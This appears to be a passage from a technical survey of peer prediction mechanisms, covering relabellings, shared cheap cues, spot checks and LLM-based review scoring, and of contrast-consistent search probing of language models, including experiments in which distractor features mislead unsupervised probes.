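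Kong's 2020 determinant-based mechanism removes the first drawback. For yes/no questions, the organiser splits the items into two halves and tallies each half in a two-by-two table of Ann's answers against Ben's. The determinant of a table is the product of the two agreeing cells minus the product of the two disagreeing cells. The payment is the product of the two halves' determinants. Two items in each half are enough, for a total of four. Questions with C possible answers need a total of 2C items.

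With four items in the balanced example, honest reporting gives each determinant an average of 2 × (0.34² − 0.16²) = 0.18, so the product averages about 0.032. If Ann garbles her answers, each expected determinant shrinks by a fixed factor. Her coin-tossing strategy halves both, which cuts her pay to a quarter. A relabelling multiplies both determinants by 1 or both by −1, which leaves the product unchanged. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the mechanism is therefore not strictly truthful.

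### When there is only one question

Often there is no set of interchangeable items. Kong and colleagues showed that an organiser can still make honesty pay strictly more than every other equilibrium on a single yes/no question, given enough reporters and full knowledge of the prior. They first showed that a yes/no scheme based on a scoring rule has between seven and nine equilibria, including some in which people report honestly after one observation and partly at random after the other.

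In their method, the organiser first chooses the payment table so that honesty pays more than every other equilibrium in which reports depend on observations. Then the organiser fines each person whenever *all the others* give the same answer. Nobody can affect their own fine, so it doesn't change which report is best for them, but it lowers everyone's pay if they all always answer "yes".

The quadratic payment table for the lopsided case illustrates how the fine works, although their method would select a different table. Without the fine, honest reporters earned 0.63 and reporters who always said yes earned 0.91. With eleven reporters and a fine of 0.50, those who always say yes earn 0.41. Ten honest reporters give a unanimous answer only about 11% of the time, so honest reporters still earn about 0.57.

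With very few reporters, honest people would often be unanimous by chance and pay the fine too, so a noisier way of answering might pay better. For a fairly unfavourable prior, in which the chance of a yes could be anything from 50% to 90%, Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 reporters are enough to make truthful reporting the best-paid strategy, though this is impossible with two.

Their result also requires yes and no to have different overall frequencies, so it doesn't cover the balanced example. In the lopsided case, the organiser expects 74% of honest reports to be yes. Two people who flipped every answer under the quadratic table would earn only 0.31, because the table pays well for matching on yes and they would rarely match on it.

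Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which uses people's forecasts of one another's answers in place of a known prior, pays in two parts. One part rewards an accurate forecast. The other part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people forecast:

answer score = log₂ (share of people who gave this answer / share that a random peer forecast for it)

In the lopsided case with an honest crowd, 80% of people say no when an item really is a no, while the typical forecast for no was about 34%. A "no" then earns 1.22 on average and a "yes" loses 1.69. If the item is a yes, a "yes" earns 0.10 and a "no" loses 0.28. Someone who saw no still thinks the item has a 0.69 probability of being a yes, but this person earns 0.18 on average by saying no and loses 0.45 by saying yes. The rare answer scores well because people forecast that few others will give it.

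Kong and Schoenebeck show that the average answer score is again a mutual information, this time between one person's report and the whole crowd's, given what a random peer already knows. The honest equilibrium therefore scores at least as high as any other, provided the answer score carries more weight than the forecast score. The proof assumes that everyone shares a prior, that observations are independent once the truth is fixed, and that the crowd is infinite, because the organiser treats the observed shares of each answer as the true ones. In their other 2016 paper, on equilibrium selection, they add that the original guarantee allows many other equilibria to tie with honesty. They offer an alternative for small groups that rewards individuals for agreement and the group as a whole for disagreement. The honest equilibrium then scores higher than every other equilibrium in which all reporters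 use the same strategy, except relabellings of the honest answers.

### Why relabellings always survive

The exception for relabellings recurs because it is unavoidable. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if the organiser knows nothing about the prior, no mechanism can always pay more for honest reports than for a consistent relabelling of the answers.

Two imaginary worlds are enough to show why. In world A, 90% of items are yes, and in world B, 90% are no. Reporters are right 80% of the time in both. Honest reporters in world A produce exactly the same pattern of reports as reporters in world B who flip every answer. The organiser sees only reports, so the average pay must be the same too. The same holds with the worlds exchanged. Now suppose that honesty paid strictly more than flipping in both worlds. Then

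honest in A > flipped in A = honest in B > flipped in B = honest in A

which is a contradiction. Collecting more items doesn't help, and neither does asking for forecasts, since people who flip their answers can flip their forecasts as well. An organiser who knows that yes is the more common observation can tell A from B, which is how Kong and colleagues escape the result. In the balanced example even full knowledge of the prior is useless, because flipping turns that world into itself.

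Kong and Schoenebeck reply that such equilibria are unnatural and risky because they require "extreme coordination". Everyone would have to adopt the same private code, anyone who misjudged it could be paid less, and using it takes as much effort as honesty while paying no more. This seems right for separate people who already share a language, since they start with the ordinary meanings of "yes" and "no" and the payments give them no reason to swap the words.

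But this reply depends on those prior meanings. A probe that starts from random values has no prior meaning for "true", so Burns and colleagues scored theirs under both possible labellings. Relabelling does limited damage, because it destroys no information and a few items with known answers would usually expose it.

### Limits found later

Zheng and colleagues asked when a strictly truthful mechanism can exist, given what the organiser knows. They first show why several items help. A reporter who expects the peer to say yes with probability 0.62 could have seen no in the lopsided case, or could have seen yes where the two answers are equally common and reporters are 74% accurate. If the organiser has a single item and can't exclude either situation, no payment can make both reporters honest, because they expect the same of the peer and so the same report is best for both. With several items,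 the peer's other reports show whether the peer generally says yes 74% of the time, which makes 0.62 low, or 50% of the time, which makes it high.

For mechanisms that score each answer separately, Zheng and colleagues turn this into an exact test. For any fixed overall frequency of the peer's reports, the forecasts that different observations could produce must fall into separate regions with straight boundaries. These boundaries must also shift in a suitably simple way as the overall frequency changes.

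They also prove a simpler requirement that applies to every mechanism, as long as people use one strategy for all items. Given a table of joint frequencies with the labels of Ann's answers erased, the organiser must know enough to restore them. If Ann could be right either 80% or 20% of the time, the organiser can't do this, and no payment rule makes her honesty strictly best in both cases. The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule meets this requirement only because it assumes that reporters do better than chance, which is a small piece of knowledge about the truth that comes from outside the reports.

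They also consider two reporters whose observations are independent once the truth is fixed, and an organiser who is at least slightly unsure how accurate the reporters are. They show that no mechanism that scores items separately can then elicit only an average, such as the mark a reporter expects an essay to deserve. The organiser has to ask for the full set of probabilities or something equivalent.

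These guarantees cover only average pay, which can be a problem under the peer truth serum, one of the mechanisms that Zhang and colleagues examine. It is a relative of output agreement that pays 1 divided by an answer's overall frequency when two reports match, so matches on rare answers pay more. In the lopsided case, a match on no pays about 3.85 and a match on yes about 1.35. If the peer is honest, an honest worker earns 1.17 per item on average, and a worker who always says no earns 1.00. But the honest worker gets the 3.85 payment on 10% of items, and the worker who always says no gets it on 26%. A worker who gets a bonus only for a very high score may therefore do better by always saying no.

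One fix is to award a prize by lottery, with a chance of winning proportional to the score. Only the chance of winning then matters, and honesty maximises it. But the result depends so much on luck that it is a poor measure of how carefully someone worked. Zhang and colleagues reduce this noise by splitting the items into groups and running a lottery for each.

The paper's own mechanism for yes/no questions, enforced agreement, fixes in advance how many of each answer a reporter may give. If the quota is 50 of each and someone says yes 74 times, the organiser changes 24 of those answers to no at random. Reporters therefore gain nothing by saying yes too often, and the organiser can score them by counting matches with a peer's answers. This guarantee assumes that the peer is honest. It doesn't show whether honesty pays more than other equilibria, and it fails when questions have more than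 two possible answers.

The table lists each mechanism's requirements and guarantees. The multi-item mechanisms all assume interchangeable items, and every guarantee except the last concerns average pay.

| Mechanism | What it assumes about the answers | Scale | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta-Ghosh | Yes/no, with reporters right more often than not; or more answers in a categorical world | 2 reporters, 3 items | Strongly truthful |
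| Correlated Agreement | Organiser knows the signs in the Delta matrix | 2 reporters, 3 items | Informed truthful; strictly truthful if no two rows and no two columns of signs are identical |
| Correlated Agreement with estimated signs | No prior knowledge of the signs | 2 reporters, many items | Informed truthful up to a small margin |
| Shannon mutual information | No prior knowledge of the frequencies | 2 reporters, unlimited items | Honesty is a best reply to anything; relabelling ties, even by one person |
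| Determinant-based | No prior knowledge of the frequencies | 2 reporters, 2C items for C answers | Honesty is a best reply to anything; relabelling ties, even by one person |
| Scoring rule with a fine for unanimity | Yes/no; organiser knows the prior; the two answers differ in frequency | 1 item, enough reporters that honest unanimity is rare | Honesty pays strictly more than every other equilibrium |
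| Bayesian truth serum | Shared prior, unknown to the organiser; observations independent given the truth | 1 item, unlimited reporters | No equilibrium pays more than honesty, but others may tie |
| Enforced agreement | Yes/no, with positively correlated observations | 2 reporters, several items | With an honest peer, honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score |

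## When reporters share an easy but irrelevant cue

The guarantees so far assume that a reporter sees only one thing about each item. A student who grades another student's essay has to read it to judge its quality, but can see its length, layout and spelling at a glance. Frongillo and colleagues mention an even easier method, basing the grade on the essay's first word. If all graders did this, they would agree perfectly and tell the organiser nothing about quality. Their grades would still vary from essay to essay, so a rule that gives no reward for constant answers would reward them well.

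Gao, who led the Halloween experiment, later studied this problem with Wright and Leyton-Brown in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016). In their model, each grader can observe two signals about an essay. The organiser wants to know the *high-quality signal*, which depends on the essay's true quality but is noisy and takes effort to obtain. The *low-quality signal*, or cue, takes no effort. In the simplest version, all graders see the same cue, and it has nothing to do with quality.

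Their theorems cover *universal* mechanisms, which work for any number of reporters above two, even if the organiser doesn't know how the high-quality signals are distributed. The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule is universal, but Miller and colleagues' payment table isn't, because the organiser calculates it from the prior. One equilibrium *Pareto dominates* another if every reporter earns at least as much in it and someone earns more. Designers had hoped to make honesty Pareto dominant, meaning it dominates every other equilibrium.

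### Swapping the truth and the cue

The first theorem is that every universal mechanism fails to make honesty Pareto dominant in some situation. The proof starts from two patterns of observations, F and G. Each is a joint distribution, which specifies how often both reporters see yes, how often only one does, and so on. The mechanism can elicit both patterns, meaning that honest reporting is an equilibrium under each.

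Suppose the mechanism pays every reporter at least as much under pattern F as under pattern G, and pays someone more. Suppose also that graders' perceptions of essay quality follow G, while their perceptions of essay length follow F. The mechanism receives only reports, so graders get the pay for F if they report length and the pay for G if they report quality. Honesty is therefore not Pareto dominant. If no such pair of patterns exists, no pattern dominates any other, so honesty still can't dominate reporting the cue.

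The second theorem takes effort into account and needs the cue to follow only one pattern, the same one as perceived quality. Both kinds of report then earn the same payment, but judging quality takes effort, so every grader is better off reporting the cue, which makes honesty Pareto dominated.

This resembles the earlier argument about relabellings, but the damage is worse because reports of length may contain no information about quality. Knowing how honest reports are distributed wouldn't help the organiser distinguish them from reports of the cue, because the cue in the second proof has the same distribution. The organiser needs something that links reports to quality itself.

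This doesn't contradict the proofs in the previous section, because they assume a single observation per item. When there are two observations, Ann's best report depends on which one Ben uses. If he reports length, she can predict his report better by glancing at the length than by reading carefully.

### How much more a cue can pay

Take the balanced example again, in which half of the essays are good and each grader judges quality correctly 80% of the time. Suppose that half of the essays are long, that length is unrelated to quality, and that everyone can see which essays are long. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, which subtracts matches across different items, the average payments are:

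| What Ann and Ben report | Match on the same essay | Match on different essays | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report quality | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both report length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ann reports quality, Ben reports length | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Both reporters reporting quality is an equilibrium, and so is both reporting length, which is useless but earns almost three times the reward. If Ann's peer is drawn at random from a crowd, she gets a higher expected reward from reporting length once more than about 26% of the crowd reports length. If judging quality takes effort equivalent to 0.06 of reward, that threshold falls to about 18%.

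Length also scores higher than quality under other measures of agreement. Shannon's mutual information is 1 bit per essay for length and 0.096 bits for quality. Under the determinant-based mechanism with four essays, the average score is 0.25 for length and 0.032 for quality.

Even if graders sometimes misread a balanced cue, reporting it earns more than reporting quality as long as they read it correctly more than 80% of the time. The cue can also be unbalanced if everyone sees it identically. If a share r of essays has it, reporting it earns 2r(1 − r), which exceeds the 0.18 from reporting quality whenever r is between 10% and 90%. The cue can earn more when there are more than two grades. Gao and colleagues calculate that a shared cue with k equally common values earns 1 − 1/k, or 0.80 for five grades, and that noisy honest reports always earn less than this. Graders could construct such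 a cue for almost any set of items, for example by applying a fixed formula to the letters of each title.

Honesty is therefore the best-paid equilibrium only if graders' honest observations predict one another better, under the mechanism's measure of agreement, than their readings of any rival cue do, and by enough to make up for the extra effort. Whether this condition holds depends on the essays and the graders, and the organiser can't establish it from the reports alone.

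Graders could report similar superficial impressions without agreeing on a code, because everyone who skims an essay gets some impression of whether it looks good. In *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown concede that students in a large class might not agree on a single superficial attribute, but point out that students who combine several, such as length, spelling, references and vocabulary, could reach similar estimates. Kong and Schoenebeck dismissed relabellings because they required extreme coordination, and a formula applied to titles would require it too, but reporting a general impression does not.

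Such an impression is usually related to quality, and the 2020 version of the model allows for this. In that case, the cue is a worse guide to quality than careful reading, but graders agree on it more. This case is probably more common in practice, and it is harder to notice because the resulting grades look sensible on most essays.

Shared tools can also supply a cue. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) explicitly conditions the usual guarantee for mutual-information scores on the absence of signals that take little effort to get. Crowd workers who paste each question into the same chatbot would violate that condition, because they would all get its answer almost effortlessly.

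### Checking some of the reports

An organiser can often get a few trusted reports, for example by asking a teaching assistant to grade some of the essays. These reports may be noisy, but they must be based on the essays' quality. In the simplest scheme, the organiser checks each essay with probability p and pays the grader according to how closely their grade agrees with the trusted report. For unchecked essays, the organiser pays the grader a fixed sum W.

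Let T be the expected check reward for honest reports, L the expected check reward for reporting the cue, and c the cost of effort. An honest grader expects pT + (1 − p)W − c, and one who reports the cue expects pL + (1 − p)W. The fixed sum cancels, so honesty is at least as good when

p ≥ c / (T − L)

Suppose the trusted grader is right 90% of the time and the check reward subtracts matches across essays, as before. An honest report matches the trusted one with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so T is 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24. If length is unrelated to quality, L is 0. With c at 0.06, the organiser has to check a quarter of the essays.

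Checking is less effective when the cue correlates with quality. If length indicates quality correctly 60% of the time, L rises to 0.08 and the organiser has to check with probability 37.5%. As the cue becomes nearly as accurate as careful reading, the required probability exceeds 100%, but by then the organiser has little reason to pay for careful reading.

Gao and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, replacing a fixed payment for unchecked essays with peer prediction never reduces the amount of checking needed to make honesty Pareto dominant. On unchecked essays, peer prediction rewards reporters for agreeing on the cue, and the checks have to outweigh that reward.

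The organiser can overcome this in two ways. The first is to check so often that a grader would rather be honest even when everyone else reports length. A lone honest grader earns 0.24p − 0.06, because honesty earns nothing on unchecked essays, while joining the others earns 0.50(1 − p). Honesty therefore earns more once p exceeds about 76%. The second is to leave the length equilibrium in place but check often enough that graders earn more when all are honest than when all report length. If all are honest, each earns 0.24p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.06, which exceeds 0.50(1 − p) once p is above about 68%.

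| Payment for unchecked essays | Shared cue (length) | No shared cue |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | 25% checked | 25% checked |
| Dasgupta-Ghosh payment | At least 68% checked | None checked |

The theorem assumes that, if effort were free and nobody checked anything, reporting the cue would be an equilibrium and would pay more than honesty. The right-hand column shows why this condition matters. Gao and colleagues verified it, with ties in some cases, for all the universal mechanisms they knew of, but only for a cue that everyone sees identically and whose values are equally common. Without any such cue, the Dasgupta-Ghosh payment already makes honesty the best-paid equilibrium, so the organiser doesn't need checks for that purpose.

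The fixed-sum scheme also gives a stronger guarantee. Honesty is each grader's best choice regardless of what the others do, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium the graders expect. Gao and colleagues report that a peer grading system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years.

They also discuss a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that uses fewer trusted reports. It arranges students in a tree, compares the top layer with trusted graders, and compares everyone else with students one layer up. If the top layer has good reason to be honest, so does the next layer, and so on down. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, but every student has to know which layer they are in. Peer comparison can evidently anchor a whole group's reports to ground truth, provided the comparisons lead back to someone the organiser checks.

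### Does the result depend on how the payments work?

In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the general conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They measure a peer prediction score by the share of items an organiser would have to check to motivate workers equally well. In their simulation, 50 workers each labelled 50 items with four possible answers. At moderate effort, output agreement did better than checking 60% of the items, and Correlated Agreement did slightly worse than checking half. But workers who made less effort gave more random answers, so they had no cue to share.

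They object to three features of the earlier model. It adds up payments item by item, although tournaments, which pay workers by rank, often motivate effort more cheaply. It fixes the size of the check reward, although a larger reward would allow fewer checks. It also assumes that graders who make no effort agree perfectly.

The second objection is right about how much checking an organiser needs, but the fixed-sum scheme still needs less than the combined scheme. If the organiser in the example multiplies every payment by ten, the fixed-sum scheme needs checks on only 2.5% of the essays. The combined scheme still needs checks on at least 58%, because the extra pay for reporting length also grows tenfold. Multiplying only the check reward by ten lowers the combined scheme's figure to about 14%.

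So the dispute is mainly about the third feature, the shared cue. Xu and colleagues argue that the theorem assumes its conclusion, because its condition amounts to saying that peer prediction cannot replace any checks. But they accept that the criticism is potentially very strong, since easy cues are common in practice. As an example, they note that people who label language model responses can judge how authoritative a response sounds much more easily than whether it is true.

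### Paying only for what the cue leaves out

An organiser who knows the cue has a fairly direct way to stop rewarding it. For example, the organiser can apply the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule separately to long essays and to short ones, which rewards only agreement that length can't explain. Graders who report length then give the same answer to every essay in a group, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest graders still earn 0.18.

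*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) develops this idea for several layers of cues. It assumes that people who know more also know how people who know less would answer. For example, someone who knows that Maine is the US state closest to Africa can guess that most people will say Florida. Under output agreement, this person has a reason to say Florida too. Kong and Schoenebeck instead ask for the person's own answer and, optionally, for the answers that less effort or knowledge would produce. A careful grader might report an essay's quality, the standard of its writing and its length.

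The mechanism then pays for each layer separately, using weights the organiser chooses. For quality, it pays for how much Ann's reports help predict Ben's judgement of quality once his judgements of writing and length are known. This is a conditional mutual information.

In their worked example, the writing and the quality of an essay match (both good or both bad) in 80% of essays, and length is unrelated to either. Graders see length perfectly, judge writing correctly 90% of the time and judge quality correctly 70% of the time. A grader who judges all three shares 0.9305 nats of information with a peer who does the same (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A grader who judges only length and writing shares 0.9190 nats with that peer, almost 99% as much. Paying for total information would therefore give graders hardly any reason to judge quality.

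Conditioning on the layers that take less effort to judge makes the relative difference much larger. The careful grader earns credit for 0.0115 nats on the quality layer, and the one who stops at writing earns credit for 0.0041. But both amounts are tiny, so the weight on quality has to be huge. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate the weights that would persuade the two most efficient of ten graders to judge quality at the lowest total payment. They are about 424 for quality and 0.56 for writing.

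Such weights also magnify errors. If the organiser's estimate of the information on the quality layer is off by 0.005 nats, which could easily happen with a hundred essays, the payment changes by about 2.1, out of the total of about 5 that the careful grader is supposed to earn. When a cue is closely related to quality, only the essays where the two differ show whether someone judged quality, and there may be few of them.

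The scheme avoids the swapping argument because careful graders can report what skimmers see, but not vice versa. With few items, the organiser must know the cues and their order in advance. With very many items, the organiser can infer the layers from the reports by grouping answers that predict one another and noting which graders can supply which answers. This requires answers to predict others in their own layer better than those in other layers, and Kong and Schoenebeck's analysis assumes infinitely many items.

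Even then, each grader has to expect that someone else will grade carefully. If nobody else reports quality, the organiser has nothing to compare a quality report with, and the effort earns nothing. The scheme also requires the careful graders to know the cue. Kong and Schoenebeck admit that it may fail if less careful reporters collude on something apparently irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word. A careful grader would have no reason to report that letter, so the organiser couldn't discount it.

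### Discounting superficial text

Written reviews contain too many cues to list. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to discount many of them at once. Its basic mechanism gives the model one reviewer's text and scores that reviewer by the log probability the model then assigns to a second reviewer's text. This is the scoring-rule idea of Miller and colleagues, with the language model's prediction in place of the known prior.

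A reviewer could do fairly well under this rule by repeating the abstract, since the other review will probably mention the same topics. The second mechanism therefore includes the abstract in the prompt:

score = log P(peer's review | own review, abstract)

The model now has the information in the abstract, so repeating it should add nothing. Before scoring, another language model rewrites both reviews in a standard format to remove summaries of the paper and similarities in style.

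The guarantee depends on how well the model predicts. If its predictions are within ε of the true distribution in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, then no other strategy can raise a reviewer's expected score by more than ε when the peer is careful and honest. A careful reviewer's advantage over a lazy one is at least the information that careful reading adds beyond the abstract and the lazy reading, minus ε. Lu and colleagues call the accuracy assumption strong. If careful reading added as little information as in the essay example, even a small prediction error could cancel this guaranteed advantage.

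They tested the mechanisms on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine learning conference. They also tested the basic mechanism on 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. Scores fell significantly when they deleted every other sentence of a review or replaced the whole review with one of something else. On the conference papers, they also replaced human reviews with ones written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two older language models. GPT-4's reviews scored lower than the human ones, and GPT-3.5's scored lower still. Scores dropped more for machine-written reviews when the mechanism took the paper's abstract into account.

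The organiser doesn't need a complete list of cues, but must either supply a text that contains them or tell the rewriting model what to remove. An abstract doesn't cover a reviewer's impression of the figures, the fame of a method or the objections that a particular chatbot tends to raise. The experiments also replaced only one of the two reviews and compared the replacement with a human review. They show that a superficial review scores badly against a careful one, but reviews by two people who used the same chatbot might still predict each other very well.

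## Probing experiments with contrast-consistent search

Peer prediction compares two people's reports, while contrast-consistent search (CCS) compares one probe's outputs for a claim and its negation. CCS has the same weakness, even though nobody is being paid. A cue that the network represents strongly can satisfy the comparison as well as the truth can, much as essay length satisfied the payment rules in peer prediction.

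### How the method works

Burns and colleagues start with a list of yes/no questions and complete each one with both answers to form a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One half of each pair is true, but the method never uses information about which one. Without changing the language model, the researchers run it on both halves and record its activations, the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes at the last word.

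The two halves differ in their last word as well as in their truth. The last word is useless and very easy to detect, so the researchers try to remove its effect from the activations before training, a step they call normalisation. They subtract the average activation of all the "yes" halves from the activation of each one, then do the same for the "no" halves.

The probe multiplies each of the resulting numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

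p = σ(θ · φ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here φ stands for the normalised activations, θ for the weights and b for the constant. The weights pick out one direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far each statement lies along it. Let p⁺ be the output for the "yes" half of a pair and p⁻ the output for the "no" half. Training adjusts θ and b to lower the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

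consistency term = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence term = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Suppose the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.3. These add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.3, so the confidence term is 0.09 and the loss is 0.10. Other outputs would give:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
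|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Hedging at 0.5 satisfies the consistency term perfectly, and calling both halves false satisfies the confidence term perfectly, so the loss needs both.

To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.75 for the cats. Burns and colleagues train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the version with the lowest loss. The loss is the same whether p⁺ and p⁻ are 0.95 and 0.05 or 0.05 and 0.95, so it doesn't determine whether a high output means yes or no. The researchers measure each probe's accuracy under both readings and keep the higher result, so even a probe with random weights cannot score below 50%.

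### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, inference between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly and taking the answer it gives the higher probability. They adjusted the prompting results so that each of the two possible answers was chosen half the time. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

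Across the other five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time and prompting 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between prompting and that probe. The gain varied a lot between models. CCS beat prompting by almost 13 points on T5 but did 2 points worse on RoBERTa. It was also less sensitive than prompting to the wording of the prompt.

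Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS could be more accurate than a model's own answers when those answers were poor. They began the prompt with absurdly wrong answers to other questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models remained accurate, but UnifiedQA's accuracy under prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that UnifiedQA internally represented correct answers that it did not output. However, Burns and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers in the opening had a similar effect, so the unusual opening may have disrupted the model's outputs rather than led it to imitate mistakes.

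A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews also averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets. It did as well as probes trained on each dataset separately, so it had not merely learned a quirk of product reviews.

Burns and colleagues explained these results with their conjecture that few features besides truth take opposite values for a claim and its negation. A search for such a feature should therefore usually find truth.

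### Any yes/no feature can reach the lowest loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems against this argument. The first needs only one line. Take any yes/no feature of the questions and call it h(q), equal to 1 or 0 for each question q. It could be whether the question contains the letter z, or the result of a coin toss. Now consider a probe that outputs

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h(q).

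A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any probe, one can pick any set of questions and replace both outputs for each question with 1 minus their value. In the cats example, the outputs change from 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.7. The answer changes from yes to no, but the consistency term stays at 0.01. The original confidence term drops from 0.09 to 0.04, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a flaw and correct it by squaring the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.04 both before and after the change. Therefore, for any probe and any choice of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and has the same corrected loss.

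This is much worse than the relabelling problem in peer prediction. A relabelling swaps every answer at once, so one known answer is enough to detect it. The CCS loss compares each claim only with its own negation, so one answer can flip without changing the others. With 100 questions, 2¹⁰⁰ different sets of answers can have the same loss, and even if 99 of the correct answers were known, the loss would not determine the last one.

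The theorems don't show that training will find any of these probes, or even that they could be linear, since a linear probe can follow a feature only if the network's activations encode that feature along some direction. Burns and colleagues could therefore still be right that real networks contain few rivals to truth, but only experiments can settle that.

### What the probes followed in practice

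Farquhar and colleagues ran five experiments on three models: T5-11B (also used by Burns and colleagues), T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions), and the larger Chinchilla-70B. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points, or seeds, and reported all 50 results. Burns and colleagues had reported only the run with the lowest loss, so their selection might have excluded some of the bad seeds described below.

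The researchers also tried two simpler methods that have no consistency loss. Both use the difference between the normalised activations of the two halves of each contrast pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then classifies each pair as yes or no by which side of zero its difference falls on along that direction. K-means sorts the differences into two clusters.

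In the first experiment, each contrast pair contained one statement that a film review's sentiment was positive and one that it was negative. The researchers randomly added the word "Banana" to the end of half the pairs and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, all the label-free methods judged sentiment well without the added words. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and PCA and k-means learned to detect the added word instead. CCS results varied by seed, with many seeds following the word perfectly.

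The effect depended on the model and the task. The words had less effect with the instruction-tuned model, although CCS still learned to detect them with some seeds. On a task of classifying short texts by topic, the true answer was more prominent than the word in Chinchilla's activations, and PCA and k-means found it. On the same task, a probe trained on the correct answers succeeded with T5-11B, so the model's activations encoded the truth. But the signal was faint, and every label-free method performed at about chance.

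In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then stated her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The label-free methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. One statement of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B. The instruction-tuned model needed several, such as "She says it's clearly positive", before the probes predicted her opinion as clearly.

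The third experiment gave the weakest of the five results. Its prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and explained that she always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not state an opinion about the text in question. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS seeds gave the wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the right answer on Chinchilla, as did the methods on the instruction-tuned model. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024, *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*) could not reproduce the effect on three other models, where CCS stayed accurate.

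The fourth experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and changed only the instructions, without adding a distraction. A plain prompt gave poor accuracy on Chinchilla. Accuracy improved when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoid common myths, whether or not it attributed them to a "Professor Smith". Laurito and colleagues found the same pattern with a similar dataset and another model, Mistral-7B. PCA rose from 66% with the plain prompt to 79% with either of the others, while a probe trained on correct answers scored 81% with all three. This suggests that the instructions made the model's existing knowledge more prominent without increasing how much of it a probe could read.

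The last experiment compared CCS's and PCA's answers question by question. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on 68% of questions, the same figure as for two honest reporters. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts. On its own this is weak evidence, because any two methods will agree more if some questions are easier than others. For example, if both methods always got the same easy half of the questions right, and each got 60% of the rest right with unrelated mistakes, their accuracy would still be 80%, but they would agree 76% of the time.

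### Why the most salient feature wins

Burns and colleagues' own results are better evidence that the consistency loss adds little. They also tried PCA, which reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out in 2023 that most of the accuracy must therefore come from the contrast pairs. The pairs already isolate a small set of differences, so ordinary statistical methods can do the rest.

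The algebra supports him. Let X be how far the "yes" half of a pair lies along some direction, and Y how far the "no" half does. CCS answers yes exactly when X is greater than Y, because the constant b is the same for both halves. PCA also answers according to the sign of X − Y, so the two methods differ only in how they choose the direction. PCA picks the one in which X − Y varies most. Laurito and colleagues expand that variance. After normalisation, X and Y both average zero, so it equals

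average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of XY

The squares are large when the values are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA therefore optimises for almost the same thing as CCS without any theory of truth, and both tend to find whichever feature separates the two halves most strongly.

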